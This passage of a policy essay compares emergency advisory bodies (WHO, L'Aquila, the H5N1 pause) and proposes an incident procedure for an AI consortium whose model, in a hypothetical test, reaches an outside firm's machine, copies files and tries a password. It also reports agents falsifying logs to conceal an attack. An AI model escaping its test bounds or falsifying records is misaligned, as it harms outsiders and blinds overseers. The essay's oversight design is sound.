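Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026). They created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. They did not create the lower level that the 2020 committee had wanted, so WHO still has no formal way to declare that an outbreak is worrying but not yet an emergency.

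In May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening a committee, which no director-general had done before. He had first consulted both countries' health ministers. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him as giving the date of the declaration as 18 May, while allAfrica's *WHO Assembly Opens Under Shadow of Ebola, Hantavirus and Funding Cuts* implies 17 May. The committee then met to advise on what governments should do, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November after the committee met again.

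This order makes good use of experts when the danger is already obvious, because they can spend their first meeting on the response. It also removes a check on an overeager director-general. Tedros's speed could have only a limited benefit, though, because WHO already knew of more than 500 suspected cases and 130 suspected deaths, so the outbreak must have been spreading for some time. Anyone who wants an AI version of the committee should therefore give as much attention to detecting emergencies as to arranging meetings.

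### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when a stronger one of about magnitude 4 struck on 30 March 2009. People were frightened, and a local technician was predicting a major earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists do not consider reliable. Italy's Major Risks Commission, a standing group of scientists, advised the national Civil Protection Department. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, arranged for experts to meet in L'Aquila the next day.

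In a phone call that investigators recorded, Bertolaso called the meeting a media operation to reassure the public. Before the meeting began, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine.

The meeting lasted about an hour. The experts said that nobody could predict earthquakes, and that a large one was unlikely in the near future but could not be ruled out. Most of them then left without speaking to the public. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some of the victims used to spend the night outdoors after strong tremors, but had stayed in bed this time because of the official reassurance.

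The claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 10^(1.5 × 2.3), or 2,800, times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few months of small tremors could not have released much of that energy. Swarms of tremors also make a large earthquake more likely, although it usually remains improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal chance is one in 100,000 per day and that a swarm multiplies it by 100. The chance over a week is then 1 − 0.999^7, or about 0.7%. The tremors had therefore not made the city safer, although an expert could still truthfully call a disaster unlikely.

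### What did the Italian courts decide?

In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific and technical experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge convicted them because he thought they had assessed the risk superficially and had given the public vague and misleading information. He explicitly rejected the description, given in many reports, that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. All seven remained free during their appeals. The president of the Major Risks Commission, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest with several colleagues, saying the commission could not work calmly under such conditions.

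An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It found their scientific statements acceptable by the knowledge of the time and did not hold them responsible for what De Bernardinis had told the public. It upheld his conviction for some of the deaths, because his reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors, but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's supreme court confirmed both results in 2015. Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate trial.

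The courts eventually separated scientific advice from public communication, which the meeting had failed to do. That separation is a fair basis for criminal liability but a less satisfactory standard of conduct, since an expert who knows that an official is misquoting the science can usually correct him. Thompson, who holds that people are responsible for their omissions, would probably ask why nobody issued a correction in the six days before the earthquake.

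The acquittals also do not remove the deterrent to advising. The experts spent two years under a prison sentence and another year waiting for the final judgment. An adviser who remembers this may refuse to serve or hedge their advice too heavily for it to be useful.

### The H5N1 research pause

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing group that advises the US government, reviewed their papers before publication. The government could convene the board, but the board's recommendations did not bind the scientists or the journals. In December 2011 the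 board recommended removing details that could help someone repeat the experiments.

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments and international organisations time to discuss the risks. They would not create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals or experiment with those that the two teams had already made. They could still study viruses found in nature.

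In February, a meeting hosted by WHO supported extending the pause beyond sixty days and eventually publishing the full papers. In March the American board reconsidered the papers in revised form and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, but the pause continued because governments were still deciding how such work should proceed.

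On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers announced the end of the voluntary moratorium on H5N1 bird flu transmission research, which had lasted 369 days. They said scientists should resume the work only where their governments had set conditions for it. The United States had not yet done so, and laboratories with American funding had to wait for its new rules, which came out in February.

The pause was easy to start because the field was small, its leading researchers knew one another, and most depended on public money and access to secure laboratories. No signatory is known to have broken it. But it began after the two teams had already made the viruses, and it had no inspectors and no agreed condition for ending. The researchers had a conflict of interest because they judged when they had met the pause's aims, as EcoHealth did when it judged its own results. In October 2014 the US government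 stopped funding a broader group of risky virus experiments, and the government, rather than the researchers, decided to resume in December 2017.

### How the groups compare

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Who decided after the advice | Legal exposure of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | 1% probability and 10 metres | 2 days from threshold to warning; SMPAG met 2 days later | Governments and space agencies | No case tested it |
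| WHO committees | Director-general's judgement | 138 days for Ebola in 2014; 7 days between the two coronavirus decisions in 2020 | Director-general | Normally immune for their official work |
| L'Aquila | Head of Civil Protection's judgement | 1 day | Civil Protection, whose deputy head spoke before the advice | Convictions, then acquittal of all six experts |
| H5N1 pause | Public alarm and the board's objection | About a month from the board's recommendation to the pause | Researchers, journals and funders | No prosecutions; the pause was not a contract |

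Meeting quickly does not guarantee good advice. The experts in L'Aquila met within a day, faster than any of the other groups, but an official had already chosen the message. Tedros overruled his committee on mpox without causing the same confusion, because he heard its advice first and presented the decision as his own.

IAWN's trigger is the best of the four because nobody had to feel alarmed, or risk offending a government, before sending the warning. It works partly because astronomers can calculate a probability that three centres will more or less agree on. WHO cannot calculate one for a new virus in its first week, and seismologists could not calculate one for L'Aquila that residents would have found useful. Groups without such a number can still agree to meet when an observable event occurs, such as a first case in a second country, and leave the harder judgement about whether it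 is an emergency to the meeting.

Hindsight makes some advice look worse than it was and other advice look better. The reassurance given at L'Aquila is famous because an earthquake followed. Officials have presumably reassured people during many other earthquake swarms that ended quietly, and were not put on trial. SMPAG's patience looks better because the asteroid will miss. A fair judgment depends on what a group's members knew, what they could have found out in the time available, and how burdensome a precaution would have been.

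There are also too few cases to measure how reliable any of these systems is. IAWN's first real warning ended in an all-clear, but if a probability of 3.1% is accurate, about 31 such asteroids will miss, on average, for every one that hits. If governments treat each all-clear as a false alarm, they may stop listening before IAWN has issued enough warnings for anyone to know whether its probabilities are right.

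## What should an emergency consultation procedure for an AI consortium contain?

Before anyone discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers had agreed on a warning threshold, who would do the calculations and who would receive the warning. A consortium can prepare similarly by writing a procedure that every member signs before the first test. The table gives a version for the seven members, with suggested time limits.

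| Design choice | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model reaches a system outside the agreed list, the monitoring fails, an outsider complains, or somebody on duty states a concern |
| Who may call a consultation | Anyone on duty at any member |
| Default action | The test pauses until the members decide |
| Votes | One member can pause for four hours, two can extend the pause to three days, and four can extend it further |
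| Deputies | Each member names three contacts |
| Time limits | Contacts answer within 15 minutes and confer within an hour |
| Affected outsiders | The coordinator telephones them within two hours of learning who they are |
| Evidence | Members stop deleting records at once, and the host saves a copy |
| Confidentiality | Nobody needs permission to warn an affected outsider or an authority |
| Restart | The evaluator's engineer and her manager both sign |
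| Drills | Two a year, one of them unannounced and outside office hours |

### What should start a consultation?

The main trigger for consultation should be something the members can observe, such as a connection to an unlisted machine, because they cannot calculate a probability of harm as astronomers can. Relying only on judgement would cover surprises, but a tired engineer would have to decide whether she was alarmed enough to disturb six other organisations. The members should also write down which log they will rely on and who reads it, to avoid a dispute like the one between EcoHealth and the NIH.

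Legal definitions make poor triggers for consultation because most describe harm that has already happened. The EU's voluntary code for developers, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also defines a "near miss", when a serious incident could have happened but did not. Members should consult about near misses too. Any list of events will leave something out, so the table also includes a stated concern from somebody on duty.

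The engineer at the evaluator and the technician at the cloud host should both be able to call a consultation directly. Allowing only the coordinator to call one would mean fewer needless meetings, but the coordinator in the example sees no logs, and WHO's experience with Ebola in 2014 shows the risk of making advisers wait for one person to convene them.

If a test intrudes on an outsider's machine, the machine's owner may be the first to notice, but has probably never heard of the consortium. The test's host can therefore publish a telephone number alongside the internet addresses that the test uses, as research projects that scan the internet often do.

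### A Friday evening under two rules

The most important choice is whether the test continues while the members decide. The following timeline compares a rule that lets the test continue until the board votes to stop it with one that pauses the test until the board decides. It assumes that people answer their phones at the same times under both rules, that no member has named a deputy, and that the board needs four of its seven votes to end a test. The engineer's manager casts the evaluator's vote and is not answering the phone. The host's technician can act but has no vote.

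| Time | What people do | If work continues | If work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 19:00 | The engineer sees the login and calls a consultation | The model keeps its access | She pauses the model and saves its state |
| 19:15 | The coordinator starts telephoning; the host saves its network records | The model lists the machine's files | The model does nothing |
| 20:00 | The second university confirms that the machine is not on its list, but thinks the list may be wrong | The model copies files | The consortium pays for idle machines |
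| 21:00 | The first developer joins and asks for more evidence | The model finds a password and tries it elsewhere | The four days of results remain intact |
| 23:00 | Three voting members have answered, one too few for a decision | The test goes on | The two universities extend the pause |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The host traces the machine to an accounting firm, and the coordinator telephones the firm | The model has had access for 14 hours | The model had access for a few minutes |
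| 10:00 | The engineer's manager answers, and four members vote to end the test | The test stops after 15 hours | The test stays stopped |

The developer's request for evidence is reasonable, and the second university is right to doubt its own list. But under the first rule, the accounting firm bears the risk while they discuss it.

The list might have been wrong. If the second university had found on Saturday morning that the machine belonged to the consortium, continuing would have done no harm and stopping would have wasted 15 hours.

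### When is stopping worth the delay?

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that the members avoid by stopping now instead of when the board decides, and C the cost of the delay. Stopping is better on average when

p × H > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a 15-hour delay costs €6,000 in idle machines and overtime, and that 15 more hours of access would do €500,000 of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1.2%. An engineer who sees a login to an unlisted machine would surely put the chance higher.

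The answer can change if the alarm often goes off for no reason. Suppose that a model really escapes on one test day in 1,000 and that the alarm catches 95% of escapes. If it also sounds on 2% of harmless days, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.5%.

If it sounds on 20% of harmless days, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and a 15-hour stop is no longer worth its cost.

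| Situation | Chance that the danger is real | Average harm avoided by stopping | Cost of a 15-hour stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 2% of harmless days | 4.5% | €22,700 | €6,000 | Stop |
| False alarms on 20% of harmless days | 0.5% | €2,400 | €6,000 | Continue |
| The same, after a quick check rules out 95% of the false alarms | 8.7% | €43,400 | €6,000 | Stop |

A consortium with many false alarms, as in the last row, should keep the automatic pause, make the first check quick and repair the alarm, rather than teach its engineers to ignore it. Suppose the engineer pauses the test for half an hour, at a cost of €200, and checks whether the address belongs to the consortium. If the check rules out 95% of false alarms and no real ones, only about one alarm in 18 leads to a long stop. The average cost per alarm is then roughly €530, much less than the €2,400 of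 harm avoided.

The comparison gives a euro lost by the consortium the same weight as a euro lost by the accounting firm. Since the firm never agreed to take part, the members have reason to stop even when the two sides of the formula are nearly equal.

Stopping a test by default can be abused. A member could pause a competitor's test just before a launch, or raise repeated alarms to win concessions on something else. The members can reduce this risk by requiring whoever calls the pause to cite a log entry or other reason within an hour, forbidding a second pause on the same evidence, and sending the funder a record of every pause. A member that raises an alarm in bad faith should lose its protection against claims for the delay. Continuing by default is easier to abuse, because a member that wants the results can keep the test running by responding slowly.

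An automatic stop suits a test because nobody outside the consortium depends on the test. But if the members were running a model that helped a hospital schedule operations, switching it off could hurt patients. The default should then be a safe fallback, such as an earlier version of the model or manual scheduling, and the members would have to check beforehand that it works.

### Deputies and time limits

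Most of the delay in the example came from unanswered phones. Suppose each member has one contact, who has a 50% chance of answering within an hour on a Friday night. The chance of reaching at least four of the seven members is also 50%. If each member adds a deputy who is equally likely to answer, the chance rises to 93%, and with a third contact it is over 99%. These figures assume that people are unavailable independently, which is untrue on public holidays.

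The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, similarly requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact. A consortium should go further and give its deputies the authority to vote, because having to call an absent manager for instructions would add to the delay.

Members could skip the quorum and let whoever answers decide. This is reasonable for pausing a test but dangerous for restarting one, since two members keen to finish could meet quickly and resume it before anyone else had read the message. The table therefore leaves the restart to named people at the evaluator.

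The procedure should also state what happens when each time limit expires. If a pause lapses after four hours because nobody extended it, the members may restart the test, but the software should not restart it automatically. If the coordinator cannot reach at least two voting members, the pause should continue until the coordinator can.

### Who tells the owner of the machine?

The developer knows most about the model, the evaluator knows what it did, and the host is usually best able to trace the address. Any of them could warn the owner, so each may assume that another already has. The procedure should assign the call to one party. The coordinator is a sensible choice because it has less to lose from an embarrassing call than the developer or the evaluator. If the coordinator has not confirmed the call by the deadline, the evaluator should make it.

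Even before members understand what happened, the owner can do a lot with four facts: when the login happened, which machine it reached, whether the access has ended, and whom to telephone. Members may want to wait because a wrong warning can waste the owner's time and an early description of the fault may be inaccurate, but the caller can say that the rest is still unknown.

The coordinator should call rather than email a general address. OpenAI's warning to the Australian government was sent to a general email address. If the host cannot identify the owner, the coordinator can ask the internet provider or the national cyber emergency team to pass on the message.

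### Which deadlines does the law already set?

Warning the owner does not satisfy a developer's duties to the authorities. Europe, California and New York each have reporting deadlines.

| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk that have signed the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved |
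| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is probably shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death because a breach can spread while the provider is still writing its report. The provider must then send an update at least every four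 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A provider that has not signed the code still has a general duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents (European Commission draft guidance, 2025), but it does not have to follow the code's detailed timetable.

The American deadlines cover far fewer events. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" must involve one of the following:

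- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

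New York uses the same definition. Both states also require a developer to contact a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The login to the accounting firm's machine would almost certainly not qualify. Even the July attack on Hugging Face might not, because nobody was hurt. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents falsified logs to conceal their actions, so a lawyer could argue that they deceived their developer. But the lawyer would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. So the states' deadlines help little with the kind of incident that happened in 2026.

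The laws may also apply to few organisations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own safety framework, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

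Consortium members that train a very large model together might count as one developer in New York, because a "person" under the New York State Senate's text can be a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". The final text exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a New York research consortium, by name. A university elsewhere that joins a large training project may therefore not be exempt.

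None of these rules requires the evaluator or the host to report, but an employee of either is free to do so. California and New York must accept reports from the public, although their officials don't have to review them. Signatories of the EU code must tell third parties about any direct reporting channels. A consortium's procedure should list these channels alongside the evaluator's duty to inform the developer immediately.

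### Keeping the evidence

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, describes the European Commission's concern that by the time a provider notices an incident, the evidence may be scattered or already overwritten. The risk is greater in a consortium because each member holds different records and deletes them on its own schedule. The host may keep network records for a week, while the evaluator keeps records of commands for a year. Every member should suspend automatic deletion when a consultation starts.

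The order of actions also matters, because switching off a machine can erase whatever is in its memory, including signs of what the model was about to do. The engineer should first pause the model. The host should then cut the machine's outside connection and copy its memory and disk before anyone shuts it down. If the pause fails and the model is still active, the host should cut the connection immediately and accept the loss of some evidence.

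At least one member other than the developer and the evaluator should hold a sealed copy of the incident records, because those two may both be at fault. Having each member keep only its own records would be simpler and would protect trade secrets, but the developer and the evaluator would then hold the only copies of theirs. The first university could hold the sealed copy without opening the files, which may include the accounting firm's private data. The EU code requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years, longer than many consortia exist, so the agreement should specify who keeps them after the project ends.

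The EU code also lists what to collect for a first report: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the response so far, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. Root cause analysis can come later. According to MLex (2025), the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The members could fill it in during the consultation, even before they know whether the law requires a report.

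### Can an early warning do harm?

A warning can expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it. If members announced that their software let an agent reach outside networks, an attacker could look for the same software elsewhere. Members may also fear that a competitor, a regulator or a lawyer will use the warning against them.

The members should vary what they disclose, and when, according to the audience. The accounting firm needs to know about its own machine immediately. Other users of the faulty software should privately receive enough detail to protect themselves. The public can wait for the technical explanation until a repair is available, but the members should set a date for publishing a summary so that it is not postponed indefinitely.

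The law already protects some early reports. California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. New York has a similar exemption. California will publish only anonymised, combined information, and its Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature the first such report on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The European Commission considers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

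These protections do not stop one member from suing another for breach of confidentiality, so the members' agreement must permit warnings to affected outsiders and authorities and protect the employee who gives one. The EU code sets a useful precedent by listing among its good practices not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they learned while working for the company, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

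### What must happen before work resumes?

The procedure should set fixed conditions for resuming the test. A board vote would be simpler and more flexible, but by Sunday the members will be tired, behind schedule and inclined to accept a plausible explanation. Fixed conditions are harder to argue away. Before the evaluator's engineer and her manager sign off, the members should find the cause and test the repair, as Raftari proposes, and also warn the affected outsiders and save the evidence.

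The members may never find the cause. Requiring one before a restart could end a useful project. The Oxford–AstraZeneca trial resumed without a known cause after independent reviewers examined the case. The consortium could allow a restart under tighter limits, for example with the outside connection physically disconnected and a second person watching. If those limits make the test useless, the members should redesign it.

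The conditions take little time to meet after a false alarm. If the second university had forgotten to list the consortium's own machine, it could correct the list, and the evaluator could check the boundary and restart the test within an hour.

### Are drills worth the time?

A drill can be as simple as telephoning every contact and recording who answers. In a discussion exercise, members talk through an invented incident, which also reveals disagreements about who may decide what. A live drill is the most demanding kind. Someone connects a harmless unlisted machine to the test network, and the engineer has to detect the connection, pause the model and save its state.

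The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends joint exercises. It draws a lesson for AI from Polaris II, a multinational exercise that WHO held in April 2026 to test how countries share information, mobilise staff and coordinate in a health emergency.

Drills take researchers away from their work. If two people from each of the seven members spend two hours on each of two drills a year, the total is 56 hours, or about €4,500 at an invented rate of €80 an hour. That is less than the cost of the single 15-hour stop in the example. The members could also replace one discussion exercise with a review of a real false alarm, for practice at no extra cost. Monthly drills would probably be excessive and might lead people to treat real alarms as exercises. To prevent this, the consortium should label every drill message as a drill, except perhaps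 the unannounced call that tests whether anybody picks up.

### Which channels exist outside the consortium?

The members may need to warn other developers about the fault they found. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It has also published guidance called *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing helps other companies protect themselves, incident reporting informs an authority, and incident response limits the damage. Posting a warning to the forum does not inform the accounting firm or the AI Office. The evaluator and the universities in the example would also need a member company to pass their warning to the forum.

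On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They would also hold a separate dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

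Specialists interviewed by VOA disagreed about the likely trigger for emergency consultation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested it would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

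Triolo also observed that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. The American rules are still incomplete. In California, a developer can take up to 15 days to report an incident to state officials, who may forward the report to the federal government but do not have to. A warning sent this way could reach Beijing weeks after an agent broke into a Chinese system. In October, the federal task force asked developers to report security incidents, which might shorten the route if companies comply.

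American and Chinese members of a consortium should exchange telephone numbers directly, because they cannot yet rely on the incident channel between the US and China. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development on 12 November. Two days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun "by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

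### How ready are other countries?

The World Internet Conference examined public information about 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. It found that seven had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises. Six had comparable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and about 40% had them for emergency response. Monitoring was more common, at 16 countries, which suggests that many governments could notice a danger but had no established way to warn others.

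These counts are rough. The 24 countries are not a random sample, since 13 are high-income, and many of the report's contributors work for technology companies. The researchers also could not count confidential arrangements between intelligence or cybersecurity agencies, though these would not help a university that didn't know about them.

The report proposes that countries name specialist contacts, agree on when to escalate an incident, set deadlines for replies and use common fields in their reports. It also describes a political push for joint response. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the chair's statement from a concurrent conference there called for international crisis-management mechanisms. An earlier report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025),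 called for the United Nations to be at the centre of the system.

An emergency consultation procedure for an AI consortium could be based on WHO's Emergency Committees. Experts in AI models, cybersecurity and infrastructure could advise one international official, who would make the decision and publish the experts' advice. A fixed number of countries should also be able to convene the experts without the official's consent, to avoid a delay like the one in 2014, when WHO took months to convene its Emergency Committee on Ebola.

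This committee would be too slow for the engineer on Friday evening, and it should not try to decide whether her test continues. It could be useful by Monday if the same faulty software were running in 20 countries, because governments would then need common advice on whether to switch it off. The committee would need the consortium's logs to give that advice, and it could get them quickly only if the consortium had saved them and already agreed to share them.
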